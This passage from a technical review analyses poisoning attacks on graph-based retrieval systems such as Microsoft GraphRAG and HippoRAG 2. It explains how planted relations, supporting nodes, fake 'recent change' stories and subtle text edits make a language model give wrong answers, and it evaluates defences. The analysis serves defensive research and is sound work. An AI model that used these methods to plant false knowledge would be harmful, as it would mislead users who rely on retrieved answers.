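With 80% of the edges removed, the score fell by only 12% of its original value. Much of this robustness probably comes from the subject matter. Similar materials often behave similarly, so a related chain is useful evidence. By contrast, knowing where one film was shot is almost no help in working out where another was shot.

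Cao and colleagues then corrupted edges instead of deleting them. They describe inverted relations, such as "inhibits" in place of "enables", as the most damaging corruption, because these produce confident wrong answers where a deletion produces a gap. The argument is reasonable, but their results barely support it. They report 89.6% "effective accuracy" with inverted relations and 90.0% of accuracy preserved after swapping entities. These figures differ by only 0.4 points and may not measure the same thing. The deletion results are scores from 0 to 1, which can't be compared with either percentage. A direct test would delete a set of edges in one run, invert the same edges in another, and count confident wrong answers separately from refusals.

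Combining deletion and corruption looks worse. Cao and colleagues report 60.5% "source preservation" after deleting 30% of edges and corrupting 15%. This is again a different measure, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of damage reinforce each other or just add up.

### Scrambled graphs that made little difference

An older experiment casts doubt on whether the graph matters at all. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained question answering models with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, froze the models, and then altered every edge in the graph. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, one network (BERT-Base) processed the question and answer as text, another processed the part of the graph that mentioned the same things, and the model combined their outputs into a score.

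The table shows the accuracy of MHGRN, one of the two models, on two question sets. The first row is for a model trained on text alone.

| Graph information | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original graph | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between random edges | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Each relation replaced by the least plausible one | 52.2 | 67.6 |
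| Every edge rewired | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Zeros in place of the graph network's output | 54.0 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by no more than a point, even with only ten edges left. On CommonsenseQA, the graph had added less than four points. The four simple changes wiped out that gain, while the trained program kept about half of it. Raman and colleagues had trained this program to make the facts implausible while keeping accuracy high. Its success shows that a graph can look absurd to a person and still help the model, but not that changes in general are harmless.

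The last row may help explain the OpenBookQA result. The model received no graph information while answering, yet it kept 4.4 points of its 6-point lead over the text-only model. Most of the benefit therefore can't have come from looking up facts in the graph. Training with the graph may have improved how the model read the text, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that received the most attention weight in MHGRN. Even with the original graph, and on questions the model had answered correctly, the raters found most paths hard to understand and few relevant, though they agreed only slightly. Showing a path alongside an answer is therefore weak evidence that the system used that path.

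Current systems depend on their graphs much more than these models did. The recent models in Canedo's tests lost most of their F1, on average, without the triples leading to the answer. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' agents readily accepted a planted claim. The trained systems that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2021 to 2023, closer to MHGRN, and lost about 12 points from deletions near the answer.

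The type of question probably explains much of the difference. MHGRN chose from a short list and could get more than half of the answers right from the wording alone. The newer tests require a name, which the system has to find in the graph or recall. A current model that can recall the answer can still respond without using the graph, so on easy public questions, edits may appear to affect it as little as they affected MHGRN.

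A graph can also influence answers without improving them. In Cao and colleagues' main experiment, simply putting the retrieved facts in the prompt scored 0.337 at predicting the properties of materials, compared with 0.340 with no graph. On the reverse task, working out how to make a material with given properties, adding the facts lowered the score from 0.345 to 0.301. They believe the model concentrated on a few correct but incomplete facts and neglected what it already knew. An attacker needs only this influence, so a graph that doesn't improve accuracy can still be worth attacking.

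Raman and colleagues' method can serve as a quick check before any attack. The tester rewires every edge at random, or swaps all the relations, and asks the same questions again. If accuracy hardly changes, the questions don't depend on the facts in the graph, and a low attack success rate on them is poor evidence that the system can resist an attack.

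## Why highly connected nodes dominate answers

LogicPoison swaps the names of hubs partly because some retrievers rank facts by how well connected their entities are. HippoRAG 2 does this with a random walk over the graph, and Microsoft GraphRAG does it by counting edges.

Hubs can be much larger in practice than in the usual tests. For *WildGraphBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built graphs from several collections with LightRAG and GPT-4o mini. The best-connected node had 50 edges in the HotpotQA graph and 967 in a graph built from web pages that Wikipedia articles cite. That web graph had fewer nodes (23,940 against 28,282), and its average node had only about three edges. Tests on HotpotQA may therefore understate the effects of hubs.

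### A random walk that keeps restarting

HippoRAG 2, the system in *From RAG to Memory* (2025), uses a graph of entities and the text passages that mention them. It ranks the passages by personalized PageRank, in which a walker starts at an entity related to the question and follows a random edge at each step, but sometimes jumps back to the start. A node's score is the long-run probability that the walker is there, as *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains.

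Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Static Graph*, write each step as

$$\mathbf{v}^{(k+1)} = (1-d)\,\mathbf{e}_s + d\,\mathbf{v}^{(k)}\mathbf{T}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}^{(k)}$ lists the probability of the walker being at each node after $k$ steps, $\mathbf{e}_s$ lists the probability of restarting at each node, and $\mathbf{T}$ gives the probability of moving from each node to each of its neighbours. The walker continues with probability $d$ and restarts otherwise. Lau and colleagues set $d$ to 0.5.

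If the walker never restarts and can follow edges in both directions, the long-run scores depend only on degree. Suppose a connected graph has $m$ edges and each node $u$ has the score $\deg(u)/2m$. At the next step, $u$ divides its score equally among its $\deg(u)$ edges, so $1/2m$ passes along every edge in each direction. A node $v$ therefore receives

$$\sum_{u \text{ next to } v} \frac{\deg(u)}{2m}\cdot\frac{1}{\deg(u)} = \frac{\deg(v)}{2m}$$

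which is the score it already had, so these scores are stable.

In the small film graph, seven edges connect the two films to the United States. Three of them touch Massachusetts, so the walker would spend 3/14 of the time there and only 1/14 at *Jaws*, whatever the question was.

Restarts keep the walker close to the question. With $d$ at 0.5, the walker takes one step between restarts on average, and a node $k$ steps from the start has a score of at most $0.5^k$, so an answer three hops away gets at most one eighth of the total score. Degree still matters, but only among nodes that the walker can reach before the next restart.

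HippoRAG 2 can restart at several nodes. It finds triples that match the question, filters them with a language model, and restarts at entities from the remaining triples. It also restarts at passages whose wording resembles the question. If the false triple (Manchester, located in, England) passed the filter, England could become a restart node. With a fifth of the restart probability, England would score at least 0.1 from restarts alone.

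### What added edges do to the scores

A chain of three nodes shows how added edges change the ranking. S is the topic entity, B is a bridge and A is the true answer. The edges are S–B and B–A, the walker can follow them in both directions, and every restart is at S. With $d$ at 0.5, the long-run scores satisfy

$$S = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 B, \qquad B = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 A, \qquad A = \tfrac14 B$$

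The solution is S = 7/12, B = 1/3 and A = 1/12.

Now an attacker attaches a false answer F to B, then tries to strengthen it with three supporting nodes.

| Graph | Score of A | Score of F |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 1/12 (0.083) | – |
| F attached to B | 1/18 (0.056) | 1/18 (0.056) |
| Three supporting nodes joined to F only | 13/252 (0.052) | 16/252 (0.063) |
| Three supporting nodes joined to both F and S | 8/540 (0.015) | 41/540 (0.076) |

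Attaching F to B produces a tie, because the walker is equally likely to reach either answer. Supporting nodes joined only to F give it a small lead. They raise its degree, but the walker can reach them only through F.

Connecting the supporting nodes to S as well gives F more than five times A's score, mostly because A's score falls. S now has four edges, so only a quarter of the probability leaving it goes to B, the only node that leads to A. GragPoison, which attacks Microsoft GraphRAG by planting documents, adds supporting relations in a similar pattern.

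An attacker who only wants to lower A's score doesn't need F. In the original chain, linking S to a single new node with no other edges lowers A's score from 1/12 (0.083) to 2/45 (0.044). Linking S to a hub with eight other neighbours lowers it to 2/51 (0.039). So 88% of the drop caused by the hub comes from splitting the flow out of S, which a link to any node would do.

The hub's size accounts for the rest, because a walker who continues from the plain node has to go back to S, while one who continues from the hub has only a one in nine chance of doing so. Even an infinitely large hub would leave A with 1/26, or 0.038. To protect a ranking against this dilution, an operator should therefore watch for new edges at the topic entity, whether or not they lead to hubs.

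### When the bridge is a hub

A hub lowers the answer's score far more when the path to the answer runs through it. Suppose B has $n$ edges, one leading to S and the others to nodes with no further edges, including A. B's score stays at 1/3 however large $n$ is, and each neighbour other than S scores $1/(6n)$. If B had 967 edges, like the largest hub in the web graph, A would score 1/5,802.

A false answer F attached to the same hub would score equally low, but the attacker can create another route to it by adding a node connected to both S and F. This raises F's score to about 1/28, more than 300 times A's. Questions whose true path crosses a hub therefore deserve extra attention in tests of this kind of retriever.

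Lau and colleagues describe the same weakness in ordinary use. To find which university Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attended, the walk must go from Curie to Gabriel Lippmann and then to the École Normale Supérieure. But Curie's links to general subjects such as radioactivity may carry more weight. The system then retrieves passages about Curie and misses the ones about Lippmann's education. Measures that give credit for partial evidence can hide this failure.

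The chain exaggerates the effect in HippoRAG 2, which weights its edges and also restarts at passages that resemble the question. HippoRAG 2 can also do well on collections with large hubs. With GPT-4o mini, it correctly answered 64.3% of the single-fact and multi-fact questions in WildGraphBench, the best result among eight configurations and ahead of plain text search at 59.8%. These questions involved no attacker, who could choose the topic entities and bridges where the ranking is weakest.

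### How Microsoft GraphRAG ranks relations

For questions about particular entities, Microsoft GraphRAG selects the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question, then collects every relation attached to them. According to Liang and colleagues, GraphRAG puts relations between two selected entities ahead of those that involve only one. Within each group, it ranks relations by the degrees of the entities they connect.

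Suppose someone adds the false edge between Manchester and England to the film graph, and the question leads the system to select *Manchester by the Sea*, Manchester, Massachusetts and England. For each edge, the table lists the sum of the degrees of the two nodes it connects.

| Relation | Both ends selected | Combined degree |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester – Massachusetts | yes | 6 |
| *Manchester by the Sea* – Manchester | yes | 5 |
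| Manchester – England (false) | yes | 5 |
| Massachusetts – United States | no | 5 |
| Martha's Vineyard – Massachusetts | no | 5 |
| *Manchester by the Sea* – Kenneth Lonergan | no | 4 |
| England – United Kingdom | no | 3 |

The true location ranks first, and the relation that completes the false path ranks last. But this order depends on the graph containing so little about England. If it also contained two true facts, each placing an English town in England, the false relation's combined degree would rise to 7 and that relation would rank first. In a graph of all films, England would already have thousands of edges, so a false edge attached to it would rank high without the attacker adding any others.

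The rule about selected entities can outweigh any difference in degree. The relation between Massachusetts and the United States ranks below the false one because the system didn't select the United States, and it would stay in the lower group even if the United States had 10,000 edges. An attacker therefore benefits from choosing a false answer whose description resembles the question.

This ranking matters only when the candidates don't all fit in the prompt. In *LiteRAG*, Coll Tejeda, García López and Barcelona-Pons (2026) ran this search with its standard limit of 12,000 tokens and again with 4,000. All seven relations in the film example would fit easily within either limit, but for an entity with hundreds of edges, the ranking determines which facts reach the language model.

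### When degree protects a true fact

High degree can also work against an attacker. Suppose the labels A and F are swapped in the last row of the table of chain scores, so that the three extra nodes represent true facts that connect S with A. Then A scores 41/540, and F, a lone false answer attached to B, scores 8/540. The attacker would have to build comparable support for F to match A's score.

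Liang and colleagues see the same protection in Microsoft GraphRAG. An entity that first appears in a planted text usually has far fewer edges than an established one, so the planted relation ranks lower and is less likely to reach the model. They give this as one reason why an attack designed for text search works less well against graph-based RAG. Another is that the model may drop the false claim or favor the true one during extraction.

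Adding an edge to a topic entity also has less effect when the entity is already well connected. In the chain, S started with a single edge, so adding one more nearly halved A's score. If S had 100 edges, another one would lower A's score by only about 1%, though the score would already be low.

This protection is strongest for well-known entities, which need it least because language models can often reject false claims about them from memory. A small supplier in a company's private records may have only two or three edges, and an attacker can exceed that number by adding a handful of edges. A test should therefore report results separately for high-degree and low-degree topic entities, bridges and answers.

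Degree also offers no protection when an attacker links two existing hubs, because a false edge between two well-known companies has a high combined degree from the start. The edge would have to be caught another way, such as by checking its source or comparing it with the model's own knowledge.

### Weighting edges by the question

HippoRAG 2 uses the question only to choose where the walk restarts. *MemORAI* (2026), which describes a memory system for conversational agents, argues that this favours nodes with many neighbours and can rank relevant material in less connected nodes too low. MemORAI's version of PageRank gives more weight to edges whose descriptions resemble the question.

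Lau and colleagues' system, CatRAG, makes three changes to HippoRAG 2:

- It adds the entities named in the question as weak restart points.
- A language model rates how useful each edge leaving a restart entity is for the question. The system multiplies the edge's weight by a factor between 0 and 5, depending on the rating. It does this for at most five restart entities and 15 edges from each.
- It multiplies the weight of a link from a restart entity to a passage by 3.5 if the passage contains one of the triples that passed the filter.

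One comparison of HippoRAG 2 and CatRAG measured reliance on hubs using the ten highest-ranked entities for each of 100 MuSiQue questions. Nodes in the top 1% by weighted degree held 45.7% of the probability under HippoRAG 2 and 42.5% under CatRAG. The drop is small, and some of the remaining share may be legitimate, because a question can be about a well-connected entity.

The gains in complete evidence were larger. In the table below, evidence is complete if the top five passages include all those the question or claim needs. The test used 1,000 questions or claims from each dataset, with GPT-4o mini for the retrieval steps and Llama 3.3 70B for the answers. The HoVer items in this test are claims that take three or four steps to verify.

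| Question set | Complete evidence, HippoRAG 2 | Complete evidence, CatRAG | Complete and correctly answered, HippoRAG 2 | Complete and correctly answered, CatRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 30.5% | 34.6% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.1% | 67.6% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| HotpotQA | 75.5% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| HoVer | 34.8% | 42.5% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Lau and colleagues say that the shift away from hubs "directly explains" these improvements, but their results don't show this. They measured hub shares only on MuSiQue and only with all three changes in place, and the biggest gain was on HoVer. Removing the extra restart points lowered the share of needed passages found on HoVer by 3.2 points, and removing the edge ratings lowered it by 1.8. Much of the benefit may therefore come from starting the walk in better places.

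Nobody has published an attack on CatRAG, but the chain suggests how one would fare. If the model rated all three supporting nodes as irrelevant, the system would set the weights of the edges from S to those nodes to zero. A's score would recover from 0.015 to 0.052, and F's lead would shrink from five times to about 10%. If the model rated those edges as highly as the true one, the scores wouldn't change at all. The ratings also wouldn't help the system choose between A and F at B, because CatRAG rates only the edges that leave restart entities.

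The model is instructed to give low ratings to neighbours that contradict the facts already retrieved. This could catch a planted edge, unless the planted triple is among those facts. Apart from this instruction, the ratings measure relevance, and an attacker writes false facts to be relevant.

Glybovets and Makarov tested checking relevance at every step of the search. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, their check raised F1 from 34.3 to 41.7 on MuSiQue and from 51.4 to 55.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, using 1,000 questions from each dataset. Retrieval also became faster because the search dropped unrelated neighbours early.

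Unlike PageRank, their method passes a node's activation to each neighbour without dividing it by the number of neighbours, so new edges at S don't reduce what reaches B. If all the descriptions in the chain matched the question equally well, the three supporting nodes would give F four times A's activation, but A's activation would stay the same. The attacker could still push A out of the results by filling the 30 places for entities.

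*Read the Route* (2026) goes further by letting the model that reads the passages adjust the restart points and edge weights over several rounds. These adjustments could steer the search away from an irrelevant hub, but they could also let a planted passage retrieved in the first round influence what the system retrieves in the next.

### Penalising hubs

A retriever can also lower the score of any node with a high degree. LiteRAG, Coll Tejeda and colleagues' system, starts from entities that match the question and decides whether to extend the search from a node $u$ to its neighbour $v$. At $k$ hops, it computes

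$$R = \text{sim}(q,v)\cdot 0.7^k \cdot H, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1 + 0.05\,\omega\,\log(1+n)}$$

where $\text{sim}(q,v)$ is the similarity between the question and the neighbour, $H$ is the hub penalty and $n$ is the neighbour's degree. The factor $\omega$ is 1 if the two nodes belong to different communities and 0.2 if they belong to the same one, so LiteRAG mainly penalises hubs that connect unrelated subjects.

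The penalty is mild. Taking the logarithm as natural, it multiplies the score by these amounts:

| Degree of the neighbour | Different community | Same community |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 967 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

LiteRAG keeps a neighbour if $R$ reaches a cut-off, which is higher when the starting entities match the question well. If the best starting entity scored 0.6, the cut-off would be 0.40. A neighbour one hop away with a single edge would need a similarity to the question of about 0.59. A hub with 967 edges would need 0.77 if it belonged to another community, but only 0.61 if it belonged to the same one.

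Coll Tejeda and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on 32 complex questions about research papers, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Removing the penalty raised the average number of tokens per question from 2,291 to 4,522 and slightly lowered the quality score, from 0.798 to 0.789. The text added by the hubs was mostly irrelevant. The experiment tested efficiency on an unaltered graph, so it doesn't show that the penalty would stop an attack.

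Judging by its formula, the penalty would make a false link to a large hub in another community less useful, but it would barely affect invented nodes, which usually have few edges. An attacker who surrounds a false answer with supporting nodes may also draw that answer into the same community as the topic entity, where the penalty is weakest.

LiteRAG also favours well-connected entities when it chooses which of the explored entities to put in the prompt. Measures of how central an entity is in the graph make up 20% of its basic score, and the share of starting points whose searches reached it makes up another 30%. Supporting nodes could raise both parts of the score.

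A harsher option is to delete the hubs. Wang (2026), in *Democratizing GraphRAG*, tested this on a personalized PageRank system that uses no language model for retrieval by removing the 1% of entities that appeared in the most passages. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of needed passages that appeared in the top ten fell from 85.5% to 85.4% on HotpotQA and stayed at 83.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while queries ran about 30% faster.

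The averages don't show that deleting entities removed a route to a needed article for some questions. Across the full question sets, the deleted entities included the title of a needed article for 4.2% of HotpotQA questions and 5.5% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. The articles stayed in the collection, and the system could often find them by other routes, but an attacker could find and target the questions that had lost a route. Wang also tested reducing the weight of edges that lead to common entities instead of deleting the entities, and found that a moderate reduction made retrieval more robust.

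### Choosing nodes near many questions

A high degree doesn't make a node a good target if nobody asks about anything near it. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, score nodes by their closeness to a set of expected questions $Q$:

$$\text{Influence}(v) = \sum_{q \in Q}\;\sum_{s \in \text{Seeds}(q)} \lambda^{\,d(s,v)}$$

$\text{Seeds}(q)$ are the entities named in question $q$, $d(s,v)$ is the number of edges on the shortest path from $s$ to $v$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A seed contributes nothing to nodes more than four hops away.

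Suppose several films were each shot in a different Massachusetts town, are linked only through those towns and the state, and are each the subject of one question. With two films, each film scores 1.06, each town 0.63 and Massachusetts 0.5. With six, Massachusetts scores highest at 1.5, followed by each film at 1.31 and each town at 1.13. As the number of questions grows, the formula scores shared connecting nodes higher relative to the others.

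After selecting targets, the attacker changes what the system stores about them. Park and colleagues tested three kinds of change: adding misleading edges, writing false associations into summaries, and altering stored scores so that the wrong nodes rank first. They used GPT-4o mini and counted an attack as successful when it made a correct answer wrong. The table shows the most effective kind of change for each system, along with the more effective of two attacks that only plant documents.

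| System and questions | What they changed | Changes | Stored structures | Success | Best document attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | edges | 300 | 6,328 | 91.69% | 85.64% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | edges | 450 | 9,328 | 88.17% | 88.68% |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | edges | 330 | 440,020 | 88.24% | 86.28% |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | scores | 49 | 311,419 | 94.44% | 87.24% |

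The most striking result used 49 changes, 0.016% of the stored structures, but it is weak evidence that added edges are powerful because those changes altered scores. The paper's formula for this kind of attack also picks the nodes with the highest stored scores, so it is unclear how much the influence formula contributed. Park and colleagues don't specify which stored scores they altered, and *From RAG to Memory* describes a system that computes PageRank after each question arrives.

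The attack also requires unusually strong access. The attacker has to write to the database after indexing, query the graph, and have a representative set of the questions that users will ask. An insider might manage this. But the document attacks need no write access to the graph, and their success rates were less than eight percentage points lower in three cases and slightly higher in the fourth. Park and colleagues compared their method with these attacks but not with random changes of the same kind and number. That second comparison would have shown how much the choice of nodes matters.

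Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that each change to Microsoft GraphRAG affected 4.57 HotpotQA questions on average. Over 300 changes, that makes 1,371 questions, but the sample had only 1,000, so the measure must count some questions more than once. The paper also attributes the 91.69% success rate to changing 0.1% of that system's structures in one passage and to changing 4.74% of them in another.

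Park and colleagues also describe the added edges inconsistently. In the method section, they write that the attack joins each target to "semantically distant" nodes, whose descriptions have little in common with the target's. In the section on detection, they write that the edges connect "semantically plausible" pairs. If the connected nodes are distant, a simple check for unlikely connections might find many of the added edges. Park and colleagues report that more than 99% of their changes evaded detection, but the two defences they tested look for unusual wording and, as they acknowledge, are poorly suited to detecting altered edges and scores.

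## Manipulating a graph through the documents it is built from

Park and colleagues' attackers changed the stored graph directly, which few outsiders can do. An attacker who can only add or edit source documents has less control, because the extraction model may leave out a false claim, soften it, or attach it to a node that no question reaches. The attacker therefore has to write text that still does damage after extraction.

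### What extraction filters out

PoisonedRAG attacks systems that search text directly. For each targeted question, the attacker plants passages that combine the question with a wrong answer. The copied question makes the passages rank high in a search, and the wrong answer misleads the model that reads them.

Liang and colleagues tested this attack on plain text search and on two graph-based systems. They planted five passages per question, asked about 300 questions on each of four subjects, and used GPT-4o mini as the language model. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered wrongly after the attack.

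| Questions | Plain text search | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 56.8 |
| Cyber-security | 97.4 | 68.4 | 63.2 |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, GraphRAG's degree ranking favours established entities. Second, the model sometimes omits the false claim during extraction, and when it reads the false and true claims together, it tends to write a description that agrees with the true one.

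The form of the claim also matters. If a planted passage states that the crew of *Jaws* shot the film in Canada and extraction keeps the claim, the graph gains an edge from the film to Canada. The chain through Martha's Vineyard and Massachusetts remains intact, so the generator can compare it with the new edge.

Extraction also discards text that states no facts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *KEPo* that a hidden command telling the model to ignore its instructions names no entities or relations, so the graph has nothing to store. The command could still reach a model that receives the original passages along with the graph.

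The table probably overstates the protection a graph gives. Any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, and Liang and colleagues don't report how many of the targeted questions each system missed before the attack. For three of the four subjects, they also wrote the questions from paths in GraphRAG's graph, so plain text search may have missed more of them than GraphRAG did even before the attack.

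Chen and colleagues made a stricter comparison and still found a large difference. They looked only at questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the system then gave the planted answer. On average, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 78% of these questions when the system used plain text search and on 32% when it used the GraphRAG search method meant for questions about particular entities.

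### One false relation for several questions

Liang and colleagues then designed GragPoison, an attack aimed at graphs. The attacker knows the targeted questions but can't see the documents or the graph built from them.

The GragPoison paper gives the example of Stuxnet, a piece of malware. Someone might ask how to detect it or how to mitigate it, and both answers depend on which technique it uses. The graph records this technique as DLL injection, a way of running code inside another program. PoisonedRAG would plant a wrong answer to each question. GragPoison plants a single false relation, that Stuxnet uses a different technique called process hollowing, and both questions then lead to advice about process hollowing. The other relations in the chain can all be true, which makes the final answer look well supported.

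To use as little text as possible, the attacker looks for relations that many questions share. Let $X$ be the set of targeted questions and $R_x$ the relations that question $x$ depends on. The attacker wants the smallest set of relations $R'$ that includes at least one from every question:

$$\min |R'| \quad \text{such that} \quad R' \cap R_x \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } x \in X$$

This is the set cover problem, which also arises in cutting competing paths. GragPoison uses the standard greedy method, repeatedly picking the relation that the most remaining questions share and crossing those questions off. In the film graph, one false relation about Massachusetts would cover the questions about both films.

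The attacker can't look up these relations, so a language model infers them by breaking each question into steps. When GPT-4o inferred the relations, the attack's success rate was only two to eight percentage points lower than with the actual graph. Keeping a graph private therefore offers little protection if an attacker can guess what people will ask.

For each chosen relation, the attacker plants a competing one that links the same starting entity to a false entity of the same type as the true one. A generator given both relations may detect the contradiction, so the planted text presents the false relation as a recent change that replaced the true one. The attacker also plants texts that introduce supporting entities and connect them to both the starting entity and the false one. This raises the false entity's degree and places more related entities in its community, which helps its relations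 and community summaries rank higher in GraphRAG.

The next table compares the two attacks on Microsoft GraphRAG. GPT-4o generated the false texts, and GPT-4o mini answered the questions. An attack again counts as successful if it leads to any wrong answer.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG, success | GragPoison, success | PoisonedRAG, tokens per question | GragPoison, tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
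| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 148.3 | 122.3 |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% | 154.2 | 104.7 |
| Medicine | 58.9% | 75.8% | 164.8 | 133.0 |
| Cyber-security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 138.4 | 116.5 |

Each false relation covered between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average. According to the paper's introduction, GragPoison uses 68% less poisoning text, but the savings in the table are smaller. On the geography questions, GragPoison used about 68% *of* PoisonedRAG's tokens, a saving of 32%, and it saved less on the other three sets. The saving was larger when the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote the texts, but it was at most 58%.

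The reduction in tokens also mostly disappears if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer to each question, because the supporting entities then have to include those answers, which differ from question to question. This version planted the chosen answer for 89.2% of MuSiQue questions but used 166.4 tokens per question, more than PoisonedRAG.

Longer reasoning chains gave little protection. GragPoison succeeded 87.8% of the time on 130 MuSiQue questions that need three hops. One false relation anywhere in a chain can break it, and a longer chain contains more relations that other questions might share.

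Neither attack changed the answers to a random sample of other questions. But random questions rarely depend on the altered relations, so this result is only weak evidence that the attacks leave questions that share a bridge with the targets unaffected.

### How much the supporting relations contribute

Liang and colleagues removed parts of GragPoison one at a time to see which mattered. They let the attacker see the graph in these tests so that mistakes in guessing relations wouldn't affect the comparison.

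The supporting relations had the largest effect. Going from none to three raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points. Five was the default, and ten added only about one more point. Subtracting just 40 points from the full attack's success rate puts it below PoisonedRAG's on all four question sets. A false relation without support is therefore a weak attack on GraphRAG, no matter how many questions depend on it.

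The next most important factor was how the text justified the false relation. Removing the claim that the relation is more recent lowered success by 18.3 points on average, but by 32.9 on the cyber-security questions and only 4.9 on the medical ones. Liang and colleagues used dates later than the model's training data, so nothing the model had learned about the period could contradict the claim. Removing the reason given for the change lowered success by 11.6 points, and no longer choosing a replacement that resembled the true entity lowered it by 5.2.

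The graphs in these tests were unusually easy to influence. The MuSiQue graph had 1,876 entities but only 823 relations, so the average entity had fewer than one edge. In the geography graph, the average was about 0.4. A false entity with five supporters and a link to the starting entity has six edges, which makes it a hub in either graph but would be unremarkable in Edge and colleagues' podcast graph, where the average was nearly five. Liang and colleagues also limited the retrieved material to 3,000 tokens, a quarter of GraphRAG's standard limit, so high-ranking false relations had less true material to displace.

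They tested the effect of size by building the MuSiQue graph from a quarter of the documents and then from larger shares. The attack's success rate fell only from 92.5% to 89.2% as the collection grew to its full size. But even the full graph is small, and a graph can stay sparse as it grows. A more informative test would add documents that repeat the true relations and give the true entities more edges.

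Some AI agents keep a graph of what they learn from conversations, and anything a user tells the agent may enter it, so an attacker may not need to plant documents. *ShadowMerge* (2026) adapts GragPoison to this setting with one message that contains the false relation and up to three that support it. The adaptation doesn't try to ensure that the false relation merges with the right existing node. If the agent stores it under a separate node, a later question may never reach it.

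### Changing words that are already there

GragPoison adds new documents, which an operator might notice. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* describes two attacks by someone who can only edit existing text, as a Wikipedia editor might.

The targeted attack picks an entity from the question and looks for the community where a small edit should have the most effect. It scores each community that contains the entity as

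$$V = \frac{(1 + D)(1 + C)}{\log(1 + L)}$$

where $D$ is the entity's degree centrality within the community, $C$ is the share of shortest paths that run through it, and $L$ is the length of the community summary. A short summary built around one central entity scores highest. The attacker then ranks the passages about that entity and its direct neighbours, giving the most weight to their importance in the graph, and has GPT-4o rewrite the top ones.

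In tests on Microsoft GraphRAG, with GPT-4o mini building the graphs, the attack changed 93.1% of targeted answers as intended for *The Little Prince*, 91.2% for Wikipedia's article on the Japanese asset price bubble, and 89.5% for its article on the 2007–2008 financial crisis. PoisonedRAG's success rate on the same texts was 69–72%. The attack's success rate rose from 55.8% with one rewritten passage to 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three.

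The attacker in this scenario supposedly has no access to the graph, but computing the score requires the graph's communities, their summaries and the entity's position in them. An attacker who could read all the source text might build a similar graph and use that instead. But extraction varies between runs, and the experiment doesn't measure how well edits chosen on one copy work on another. The 93.1% is safer to read as the result for an attacker who can see the graph but not edit it.

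The second attack aims to lower accuracy on all questions. An extraction model relies on pronouns, repeated names and phrases such as "the town" to link passages about the same thing. If an editor makes these references vaguer, the model may create two nodes for one thing, or leave out an edge because it can't identify the node to attach it to. For example, one passage might say that a film crew worked in Manchester, and a later one might place "the town" in Massachusetts. If an edit makes the second reference too vague to identify, the graph can lose the connection between the film and the state. This affects retrieval in the same way as deleting an edge, even though neither passage contains anything false.

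After this attack, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. In the larger of the two texts, Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, the attack changed 60 of a reported 134,072 words, or less than 0.05%. Swapping words for synonyms, without targeting references, reduced accuracy only to 85% on both systems. The synonym test also involved rebuilding the graph from altered text, so ordinary variation between builds probably doesn't explain most of the fall in accuracy.

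Factors other than the edits may explain much of the change in the graph. On the war article, Microsoft GraphRAG extracted 379 edges before the attack and 390 after it, but only 28% of the original edges survived. The graph lost more than four of its original edges for every word changed, which is hard to attribute to the edits alone. Because the total barely changed, an operator who only counted nodes and edges would see nothing wrong.

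The tests of both attacks used only 20 to 30 questions per text. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, as a 20-question test would produce, so the fall from 95% to 50% may represent nine answers. The word counts look too high. The paper gives 94,496 words for *The Little Prince*, but English translations run to roughly 17,000, so the researchers may have counted characters. If they did the same with the war article, the attack changed closer to 0.3% of its words, which is still a small edit but several times larger than the headline figure.

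### Inventing a history

The most effective part of GragPoison's cover story was the claim that something had recently changed. KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) builds its whole attack on that claim. The attacker first asks the system the question to learn the true answer, then plants a text containing a dated story: an invented earlier state, the true fact, and a later development that supposedly made the false answer correct. Because the text mentions the true fact, extraction connects the story to nodes that the question already reaches. The story presents the false answer as more recent, which can lead the generator to prefer it even though the true answer is also in its context.

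Chen and colleagues justify the design with a measure called conditional perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier to predict from what came before:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here $X$ is the existing text, $Y$ is the planted text and $|Y|$ is its length in tokens. A false claim of 20 tokens with a probability of $10^{-40}$ has a perplexity of 100. If it follows 20 tokens of invented history that have a probability of $10^{-20}$ and make the claim almost certain, the perplexity of all 40 tokens is about 3.

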